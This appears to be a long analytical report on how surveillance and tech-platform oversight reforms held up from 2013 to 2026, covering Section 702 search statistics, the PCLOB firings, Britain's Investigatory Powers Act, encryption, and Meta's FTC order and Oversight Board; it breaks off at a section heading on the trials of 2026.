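In January 2014 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which set rules for signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals). Its main change was to give foreigners some of the privacy protection Americans had. Agencies now generally had to delete a foreigner's personal information after five years, and could share it only if they could share similar information about an American.

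The directive also limited what agencies could do with data collected in bulk. They could use it only against espionage and other foreign threats, terrorism, weapons proliferation, cyberattacks, threats to American forces and international crime. These categories are broad, and the limit did not apply to collecting the data.

A later president could cancel the directive with a signature. It changed procedures more than the volume of surveillance. Childress (2015) pointed out in *How the NSA Spying Programs Have Changed Since Snowden* that the NSA could still keep anything it collected for five years, and longer if the director of national intelligence saw a security reason. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told her that the changes were an improvement on "the Wild West" but not a substantial one.

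Enforcement stayed inside the government, and outsiders had little evidence of how well it worked. In 2013, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some NSA employees had used their access to look up romantic partners. Senator Charles Grassley asked the Justice Department that year what had happened to the employees, and Childress found that he was still waiting for an answer in February 2015.

Obama also ordered changes to the phone-records programme in January 2014. Analysts normally needed the court's approval before searching for a number, and could follow its contacts for two hops instead of three. If each phone had 100 contacts, the two-hop limit would cut the results from about a million numbers to about 10,000. But the NSA went on collecting everyone's records. The oversight board noted that Obama could end the programme at any time without Congress, but he kept it while asking Congress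 for a replacement.

### Outside advocates in the FISA court

Former FISA court judges told the oversight board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on individual wiretaps, but that opposing arguments would have helped greatly when they considered new surveillance programmes. The board recommended a panel of private lawyers whom the judges could call on in important or novel cases. Even Brand, who thought the court already worked well, supported the panel.

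Congress created the panel in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, so neither the president nor the agencies can abolish it. The reform is still fairly modest, because the judges decide when an advocate takes part. Edgar writes in *Beyond Snowden* that the court had almost never heard from anyone but the government before the act, and that afterward outside lawyers routinely appeared to argue for privacy. An advocate in 2006 could have told Judge Howard about the privacy law that the government left out.

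### The USA FREEDOM Act

An earlier version of the act failed in the Senate by two votes in 2014. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and the appeals court's ruling in May made a simple renewal harder to defend. Congress passed the act in June.

The act banned bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies would keep their own records, and the government would need the court's permission to obtain those linked to a particular suspect. This binding reform, which only Congress could undo, changed daily practice more than any of the others. The NSA had been taking in billions of records a day. It collected about 151 million in all of 2016, the first full year of the new system.

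The agency did not lose much when Congress ended the old programme, which the board thought nearly worthless. It had covered only a few large phone companies, partly because the NSA wanted to keep it secret. *Why the NSA Should Thank Edward Snowden* (Edgar, 2017) reported that analysts could reach data from more companies after the change. Congress left Section 702, which officials valued far more, largely intact. Obama's review group had recommended requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages, but the administration settled for limits on when prosecutors could use those messages as evidence.

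### Whether it took a leak

Officials who had defended the programmes conceded that the leaks had led to the new openness. Although Litt considered Snowden's actions criminal, he said in March 2014 that the leaks had "forced the Intelligence Community to rethink our approach to transparency and secrecy", in remarks that Aftergood reported. Litt also thought the leaks would have done less harm if the agencies had been more open beforehand.

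Edgar's evidence is stronger, because he had tried working from the inside. As a White House privacy official he could make his case directly to the people who set policy, but Obama's aides showed little interest until the leaks. He concluded that a junior contractor could not have achieved more through internal channels. One partial exception is that the NSA had already stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk, after repeated violations of court orders, because it decided the programme was of limited value. Insiders could evidently end a programme that was not working, but they did not tell the public it had existed.

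Litt said the leaks had "unquestionably" damaged national security and that the full extent of the damage would take years to emerge. He cited an extremist who had told others to stop using a communications service because it was "part of NSA". He also complained that technology companies that used to cooperate now felt they had to oppose the government. Outsiders can't check most of the claimed damage, because the evidence is classified. In 2016 Jack Goldsmith, a Justice Department official under Bush, judged that the NSA had emerged from the affair "in astonishingly good shape".

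The damage was probably real. Even Edgar, who thinks Snowden deserves thanks, believes it was, and writes that Snowden exposed legitimate operations against China and other rivals, in some cases with no obvious benefit to anyone's privacy. That is a good argument against releasing documents about those operations, but a much weaker one against revealing the phone-records programme, which the oversight board could not connect to a single foiled attack.

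## 2015–2026: how the Snowden reforms held up

The phone-records programme that Congress narrowed in 2015 lasted less than four more years, and the NSA closed it voluntarily. Section 702 survived, and the number of foreigners the agencies target under it has risen in every year but one since the government began publishing the figure. Most of the debate over Section 702 has been about the Americans whose messages the NSA collects incidentally, and how freely the FBI may search for those messages.

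### The end of the phone-records programme

The USA FREEDOM Act limited the NSA to records within two hops of a suspect, but two hops can still include many people. In 2017 the agency received about 534 million records, more than three times the 2016 total, under orders covering 40 targets. That is roughly 13 million records per target, although the count included duplicates.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the new system since 2015. Phone companies had been sending some records that the agency had no authority to hold, and its staff could not separate them from the rest. The NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. The public found out in March of that year, when a congressional aide mentioned on a podcast that the agency had not used it for months.

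The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, had nevertheless asked Congress to make the power permanent in case it became useful later. Congress let Section 215 expire in March 2020, during a dispute mostly about other parts of the law, and the FBI went back to the narrower pre-2001 rules on business records.

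The ban on bulk collection under Section 215 held, as far as outsiders can tell. It probably helped that the programme was expensive and nearly useless, so the NSA had little reason to fight for it.

### Counting the FBI's searches

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, has published yearly surveillance statistics since 2014. Congress made many of them mandatory in 2015 but exempted the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data. ODNI later chose to publish the number of those searches too, and in April 2022 it reported that the FBI had run up to 3.4 million in the year to November 2021.

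The FBI then changed how it counted. The original figure included repeated searches, but the newer method counts an email address once, no matter which staff search for it or how often. The recalculated figures for 2021 and 2022 come from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and the later ones from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans, without duplicates |
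|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The new counting method explains very little of the fall. Between 2021 and 2022, searches dropped 94 per cent by the old method, from 3.4 million to about 204,000, and 96 per cent by the new one. But 2021 was unusual because the FBI ran about 1.9 million of that year's searches in large batches to look into possible victims of foreign hackers, including companies that run critical infrastructure.

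Much of the remaining fall probably came from a software change. The FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data by default when an employee searched for a name, but from mid-2021 staff had to select it. The likely cause of the change was pressure from the FISA court and from Justice Department lawyers, who had been finding improper searches for years. Publicity about the 3.4 million figure cannot have caused it, because the public didn't see that figure until almost a year later.

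In an opinion from April 2022, which the government released 13 months later, the court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". Staff had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, people arrested at the protests over George Floyd's murder, and 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The Record reports that the FBI also searched for a member of the House Intelligence Committee. These searches broke the rules at the time, which required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

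The published total showed that the FBI was searching for Americans on a scale few people had imagined, but auditors had to read individual searches to find out which ones broke the rules. The total was still useful because members of Congress could cite it in public when the law next came up for renewal.

### The rules of 2024

Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, for only two years, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The House came within one vote of requiring a warrant for searches for Americans, but the amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The act instead set these rules for the FBI:

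- Before searching for an American, staff must write down a justification and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer.
- A lawyer must approve every batch of searches, whatever its size.
- The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.
- Staff may not search solely for evidence of a crime, except to meet a legal duty to disclose or preserve evidence, or to help prevent death or serious injury.
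- Staff who break the rules face escalating penalties, and their supervisors face consequences too.

ODNI notes that the act wrote into law several measures the FBI had already adopted, so the FBI could no longer revoke them on its own. Congress also ended the FBI's exemption from publishing its search figures. But the same act widened the surveillance by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and requiring more kinds of companies to help.

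The number of FBI searches fell by 90 per cent in 2024, the year the act took effect, then rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. At most about half of that rise could have come from searches for evidence that the government might have to disclose or preserve for court cases, which went from 113 to 1,081. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, highlights a 94 per cent drop between 2022 and 2025. That figure is correct, but on its own it doesn't show that searches rose in 2025.

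The figures are still hard to interpret. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans, and batches accounted for 3,486 of the 2025 searches. The true number of Americans may be much lower than 7,413. But a name that agents search for every week for a year counts only once. The share of searches that returned any Section 702 data fell from 38 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Record. This could mean agents were searching on weaker grounds. ODNI points out that an empty result can also be useful, because it may clear someone whose name resembles a suspect's.

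Other agencies moved in the opposite direction. Together, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI. The comparison is rough because the NSA's part of that total counts terms its lawyers approved, whether or not anyone used them. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, up 20 per cent in a year and almost four times the 89,138 they reported for 2013. The reforms since Snowden have restrained how the FBI uses the data far more than how much the government collects.

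### Section 702 lapses and the surveillance continues

The two-year extension ran out in April 2026. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) describes an overnight standoff that month in which members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement. It ended with a ten-day extension. Congress then postponed the deadline again, and by June Guariglia (2026) was complaining in *The 702 Ultimatum* that it had been doing so for months.

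President Donald Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Senate Democrats warned that this would make an extension of the surveillance law harder to pass (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*). Some hard-line Republicans already opposed the programme (Washington Examiner, *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*). On 11 June the House voted down an extension. The law lapsed at the end of 12 June, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

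The government had told Congress that it relied heavily on Section 702. More than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on it, according to an official figure quoted by Michigan Public (2026), and two senior Republican senators warned of a "potential significant gap" in collection. But the surveillance continued. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that the FISA court had already approved another year of it, until March 2027, and that this approval outlasts the statute. EPIC campaigns for privacy and wanted the law changed, so it had a reason to play down the risk of a lapse, but news reports described the court's approval the same way.

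Congress puts expiry dates in surveillance laws so that agencies have to justify their powers again. Here the date gave Congress less leverage than it seemed to, because the government could get a year's approval from the court shortly before the deadline. The approval covers the agencies' procedures for both collecting and searching the data, so at least some limits on the FBI should also have survived the lapse.

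The court has become less compliant than it appeared to be in its early years. In January 2025 it refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause. In February it rejected the first application to use Section 702 against drug traffickers, and approved it in April only after the NSA and the CIA had tightened their rules on Americans' information.

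The public knows about both refusals because the government released the opinions. The 2024 act gives officials 180 days to review the court's significant opinions for release. In 2025, they published the February opinion after exactly 180 days and another, from March, after 178. They probably would not have published them so soon without the deadline.

In 2026 this seems to have broken down. The court issued its latest opinion approving Section 702 in March. The two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, and Senator Ron Wyden read their letter into the record on 30 April. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* found no sign that it had been published. If the 180-day limit applies to that opinion, it ran out by the end of September. A month later, Laperruque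 (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to conceal the court's criticism. Outsiders cannot properly judge the first accusation without reading the opinion, but the second shows that the 2024 act's deadline does little if nobody enforces it.

Pulte had served only briefly when, in July, the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to replace him. Pulte had overseen repeated staff cuts at ODNI, which compiles the transparency reports, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*.

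### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had done more than any other official body to explain the phone-records programme to the public. In 2023 three of its members, all Democrats, recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before reading the results of searches for information about Americans. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House began asking the board's Democrats to resign, and it dismissed all three when they refused. That left one member, too few for the board to take formal decisions.

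Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their complaint alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had demanded an explanation from the NSA in 2009. In May 2025 he ruled the dismissals illegal and ordered the government to reinstate the two members. If the president could remove members at will, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

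They did not get their jobs back for long, if at all. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. The legal question is whether Congress, which gave members six-year terms, also restricted the president's power to remove them. In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (*Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The Supreme Court has since ruled in that case. On 13 November 2026, 22 months after the dismissals, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the board's members.

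The board has kept publishing. In September 2025 it issued a review of the privacy rules that had replaced most of PPD-28, Obama's directive on foreigners' data. The replacement followed a 2020 ruling by the European Union's highest court, which struck down an agreement under which companies sent Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. To get a new agreement, President Joe Biden signed an order in 2022 that kept parts of PPD-28, added further safeguards and let people in approved countries seek a remedy for unlawful surveillance. Pressure from a foreign court had thus strengthened protections that any president could have cancelled. A president can cancel Biden's order too, but American companies would risk losing the data agreement.

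According to ODNI's summary, the board's review found that the agencies had successfully updated their policies and procedures. These updates are worth having, but Meyer and Rowan's work on symbolic compliance is a reason not to treat them as evidence of how analysts behave.

Congress created the board by statute, so a president cannot abolish it alone but can leave it with too few members to act. An overseer is only partly outside the institution it oversees when its members depend on the president for their appointment, and perhaps for keeping their jobs.

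### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was copying data in bulk from undersea cables. Parliament responded with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which set out the agencies' bulk powers openly in law and kept nearly all of them. The Act also let ministers order internet companies to store, for up to a year, records of the services each customer connects to.

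In return, the agencies came under stricter supervision. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve a minister's warrant for interception or bulk collection before it takes effect. The commissioners' inspectors also visit the agencies and examine their records. American judges, by contrast, approve the Section 702 programme once a year and depend mostly on the government to tell them how it is going.

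Critics said the act mainly ratified mass surveillance. Snowden called it "the most extreme surveillance in the history of western democracy". The best evidence for the charge was a British tribunal's ruling in October 2016, a month before the act became law. The tribunal found that the agencies had breached human rights law for years by secretly collecting communications data and personal datasets in bulk, until the government admitted the practices in 2015. The act then authorised much the same kind of collection.

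The government could answer that the powers were useful. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined classified cases in 2016 and found a proven case for most of the bulk powers, whereas the American board had found almost no value in the NSA's phone records. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's earlier system of bulk interception partly because nobody independent of the government approved the warrants, a flaw the act had already fixed. The critics were right that Parliament legalised what Snowden exposed, but Parliament also changed how the powers were supervised.

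Britain published error counts even before the act. In 2015 police and other public bodies obtained about 760,000 items of communications data, such as the name of a phone's owner. The commissioner responsible at the time recorded 1,199 errors, roughly one for every 600 items, and judged 23 serious. In some of the serious cases, police went to the homes of innocent people, often because somebody had mistyped an internet address.

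Such counts rely heavily on organisations reporting their own mistakes, and the case of MI5, the domestic security service, shows how badly that can fail. In early 2019 MI5 told the commissioner that one of its systems was breaking the rules on storing and deleting people's data. Its staff had known for about three years. Many of the details came out through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019. For part of that time, judicial commissioners were approving MI5's warrants on the understanding that it was handling the data properly. The new inspectors had the power to look at the system but did not find the problem before MI5 reported it.

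### Whether openness built trust

After the leaks, public opinion turned against the NSA's programmes much more than against the agency itself. In Pew Research Center polls, approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014. The agency had a favourable rating of 54 per cent in October 2013 and 51 per cent in January 2015, a difference too small to mean much. In January 2014, half of respondents told Pew they had heard nothing about the reforms Obama had just announced.

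People's views of surveillance depended a great deal on who was president. In an ABC News/Washington Post poll in January 2006, under Bush, 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats called NSA surveillance acceptable. When Pew asked in June 2013, under Obama, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The two polls described different programmes, but that could hardly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Gallup found a similar pattern in views of the FBI after the bureau began investigating Trump's 2016 campaign. Between 2014 and 2017, the share of Republicans who thought the FBI was doing a good or excellent job fell from 62 to 49 per cent, while the share of Democrats rose from 60 to 69 per cent and the overall share stayed at 58 per cent.

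Intelligence officials had hoped openness would change these views. In 2018 Coats described transparency as "a foundational element of securing public trust". FAS's *DNI Says Build Trust in Intelligence Through Transparency* replied that dozens of advances in openness under Obama had done little for trust and that most people had ignored them. It recommended "admissions against interest", meaning disclosures that make an agency look bad at first but build its credibility over time. In a follow-up, *Intelligence Transparency to Build Trust*, Aftergood (2018) acknowledged that the agencies were already doing some of this by publishing reports on their own violations of Section 702, but wrote that there were "no known data to support" the conclusion that it had built trust.

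His observation still looks right, but it doesn't show that openness fails. Nobody has run a good test, and one would be hard to design. Few people read compliance reports, and those who hear about them in the news mostly hear about the violations. Any gain in trust would also be hard to detect among the much larger swings between the parties.

The FBI's recent history suggests that the agencies should not expect much credit from the public for improving. Its searches for Americans fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2024, and ODNI published the figures every year. During the same period Republicans' opinion of the bureau got much worse, especially after agents searched Trump's Florida home in August 2022. The record does support Aftergood's more modest claim that the disclosures had directed attention to "actual, not speculative problem areas". Congress wrote its 2024 rules for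 the FBI's searches, the problem that the published figures and court opinions had exposed.

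## 2013–2026: technology companies after leaks

Snowden's files also exposed the companies that supplied data to the NSA, which put those companies at risk of losing customers. One slide listed nine companies in the Prism programme, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. Many of their users lived abroad and had little protection under American law. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology firms, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years.

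### Encryption after Prism

Prism relied on legal orders, but on 30 October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and GCHQ were also copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's foreign data centres, without telling either company. Google encrypted messages from users' computers to its servers but not on those links, and an NSA drawing had a smiley face at the point where the encryption was removed.

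Google had begun encrypting the links between its data centres before the press reported in October 2013 that the NSA was tapping them, and had sped up the work that summer. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links in March 2014, and Microsoft announced a similar programme. The encryption stopped anyone from reading the traffic by tapping a cable, but it did not affect Prism, because the companies could still read the messages on their servers and had to hand them over when ordered.

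End-to-end encryption goes further because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it or give its text to the government. WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014, finished extending it to more than a billion users in April 2016. Facebook made it the default on its Messenger service in December 2023. Apple took a related step in September 2014, when it released iPhone software that prevented even Apple from unlocking a locked phone. None of this hides metadata, so WhatsApp can still tell who is messaging whom.

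The best evidence that these changes mattered is a complaint from James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, who said in 2016 that Snowden's leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

### Counting government requests

Google had published counts of government requests for users' data since 2010. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple issued their first reports in the second half of 2013, when they wanted to show that they did not give the NSA free access. The law barred them from giving figures for national security orders, so several companies sued in the FISA court. The Justice Department settled in January 2014 by letting them publish ranges, such as 0 to 999, and Congress wrote a version of these terms into the USA FREEDOM Act. Twitter sued to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

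Companies still publish transparency reports, but readers can learn little from them about how a company behaves. A company that fought a surveillance order could publish much the same count of orders as one that gave in at once. Yahoo fought an order in secret in 2007 and 2008, until the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public learned of this only in 2014.

### Whether encryption is harder to reverse than a policy

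Privacy campaigners often argue that a technical change outlasts a promise, because a company can't be persuaded to share messages it is unable to read. Governments have tested this several times. In February 2016 the FBI got a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it break into the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to unlock the phone. But Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had abandoned a plan to encrypt iCloud backups end to end after the FBI objected. Apple did not offer the feature until December 2022.

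Britain then secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act, to provide access to those backups. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British customers. American officials announced that August that Britain had backed down, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. In March 2026 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced without any such order that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages in May, saying that few people had turned it on.

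A company can remove encryption with a software update, and a government can push it to do so, but this is much harder to do secretly than dropping an internal policy. Apple could not switch off the protection for British customers who already used it, so it had to ask them to do it themselves, which made it public that something had changed. By contrast, the NSA dropped its self-imposed limits on domestic spying in 2001, and the public did not find out for four years.

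The changes probably lasted as much because of commercial interest as because of the technology. Apple earns most of its money from devices and can advertise privacy as a feature. Google and Yahoo lost very little business by encrypting the links between their data centres, since they could still read everything and use it to sell advertising. The changes protected users from governments far more than from the companies.

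### Cambridge Analytica and the 2019 order

In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy. The data came from a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about their users' friends. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

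Facebook had closed that route to new apps in 2014 and to existing ones in 2015. It learned about Cambridge Analytica from a newspaper in December 2015. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the people affected. For the next two years it warned investors that someone might misuse its data, when this had already happened. It later paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million over the warnings.

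Facebook was already under a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which required an outside assessor. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. For roughly the last 14 months of that period, Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica and had not told the people affected.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, as Engadget's *Facebook will pay $5 billion fine for Cambridge Analytica data breaches* (2019) reported, and accepted a new order lasting 20 years. It works through several layers:

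- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and write down its decisions.
- Compliance officers send a quarterly report to the chief executive and an independent assessor, and the FTC can ask for it.
- The assessor reports each quarter to a new privacy committee of the board. The FTC (2019) can approve or remove the assessor, which it is illegal for the company to mislead.
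- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance every year, according to the Department of Justice.

The FTC described the aim of its deal with Facebook as "removing unfettered control" by Zuckerberg over privacy decisions, as quoted in Next TV's *FTC Levies $5 Billion Facebook Fine*. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, objecting that it didn't change the business of collecting data for advertising and that it protected executives from claims over past conduct. The fine was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and the company's share price rose when news of the amount leaked.

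The order is much stronger than the one it replaced, and its assessor has been harder on the company than PwC was. In May 2023 the FTC cited gaps that the assessor had found in the privacy programme, accused Facebook of breaking the 2019 order, and proposed to bar it from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta called this a political stunt and went to court to stop it. Outsiders know about the gaps only because the FTC chose to act on them.

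Americans told pollsters they were upset with Facebook, but most kept using it. Pew found in 2018 that 26 per cent of adult users had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, yet 68 per cent of adults used Facebook that year and 69 per cent did the next. This is weak evidence of trust, because people whose family and school groups are all on Facebook have little alternative.

### The Oversight Board

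In 2018, Zuckerberg had the final say over every post on Facebook, and he proposed giving up some of that power. The Oversight Board, a panel of academics, journalists, former politicians and others, selected its first cases in October 2020. Its powers are narrow. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject recommendations about its rules as long as it responds within 60 days.

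Meta's Oversight Board had published more than 200 decisions by December 2025, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. That is a small number for services with billions of users, and some decisions took most of a year. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's chairs, told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that single rulings meant much in themselves, so the Board's recommendations matter more.

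*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, says Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. That figure probably includes recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta said described work it already did. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), published a few months earlier, included both in its figure of 74 per cent of 317, and Meta is unlikely to have completed all the unfinished ones in the meantime.

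Some recommendations changed what happened on the platforms. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", near the name of a person it had banned as dangerous. After it relaxed the rule, the Board's own data team found a 19.5 per cent rise in widely viewed posts containing the word. Since 2024 Meta has also told users which rule it says they broke. It has been less willing to release data that would let outsiders check how accurately it enforces its rules. When the Board asked for the figures Meta uses to judge its enforcement of the rule on violent speech, Meta did not provide them.

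Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust from which it cannot take money back, though it can decline to add more. On 19 March 2026, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) stated that the Board had become "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Two weeks later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned more cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases. In May, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that the Board had funding through 2028. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had transferred only part of the money for 2028, and the Board wanted to work for AI companies but could not proceed because Meta had not agreed to change the Board's founding documents.

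Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board from the start, thinks the funding makes members less willing to push back, and gave it a reluctant C. Even so, in October 2026 the Board's chairs issued a public statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. Telling a glitch from suppression would require access to Meta's systems, and the Board relies on Meta to answer its questions.

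### Frances Haugen's documents

The Board could not ask about some of Meta's problems because it did not know they existed. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving the company. She identified herself publicly in October and testified to the Senate two days later.

The most damaging documents were slides about Instagram and teenagers. One from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another, among teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

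Facebook answered that the newspaper had misread its research. It said that the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already had body image problems, that some of the samples were tiny, and that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These statistical objections are fair. Surveys that ask people what caused their distress are weak evidence of cause in either direction, so the slides are weaker evidence of harm than the headlines implied. They are better evidence of what managers had been told while the company publicly played down the problem.

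Haugen's papers also described "cross-check", a system that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users extra review before removal. Posts that broke the rules stayed up while they awaited review, which is when most people see them. The Oversight Board, which could examine the system properly only because of the leak, made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted to the Board that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape the rules. It later reported that, for 90 per cent of tasks in the review queues, the time to a decision fell by 96 per cent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. The figure comes from Meta itself, but it measures the delay that caused the harm, and this is about the clearest case of a leak improving Meta's conduct.

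Zuckerberg asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them it was safer not to look.

### What outsiders could no longer see

Facebook had already been giving outsiders less data since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2018 it restricted the interfaces that apps had used to collect data. This was a sensible response, but it also broke tools that academics relied on. Facebook promised researchers a large dataset in exchange. In 2021 they learned that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users.

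That August, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with the help of volunteers. It cited the FTC's privacy order, which was meant to protect users from the company, as one reason. The FTC replied publicly that the order did not forbid exceptions for research in the public interest.

Facebook also closed CrowdTangle, a tool it had bought in 2016 that journalists used to see which public posts were spreading. Right-wing commentators often topped its rankings. This embarrassed executives, who said the rankings measured reactions to posts, not how many people saw them. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in 2022 and shut the tool down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election.

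Meta correctly replies that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds more data, including how often people viewed a post. Turner reports that the company kept expanding access to it in late 2025. But researchers have to apply, and most news organisations do not qualify. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaking its duty under EU law to give researchers adequate access to public data.

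On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, which it had started in December 2016 after complaints about false election stories. It also loosened its rules on speech about immigrants and transgender people, and stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations. Zuckerberg said the old system censored too much, and the company estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes. According to Platformer, the announcement surprised the Oversight Board, which initially welcomed it.

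Meta's figures for the following months partly support its argument. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half, while the share of Facebook views that went to bullying or violent material rose only slightly. Nobody outside the company can check either number. Meta had made its 2016 promise under pressure, and dropped it when pressure came from the other side.

### Claims of suppressed research

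In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta had suppressed research on the safety of children using its virtual-reality headsets. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager had the recording and notes deleted. Documents the group supplied showed that within weeks of Haugen's disclosures, lawyers had proposed ways to limit the risk from sensitive studies, including running them under attorney-client privilege, which can keep them out of court.

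Meta said the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false story. It pointed out that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. But the complaint was about which questions researchers could ask and what happened to the results, and the number of approved studies does little to answer it.

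That autumn, according to Platformer's summary, a judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that Meta's lawyers had told staff to block or delete research on teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's legal liability. This conclusion was closer to the employees' account. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that it had destroyed no findings.

Meta has also tried to limit what former staff say. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of public policy there, published a hostile memoir in March 2025. Meta called it out of date and partly false. The company persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting the book because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left, but it still became a bestseller.

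### The trials of 2026

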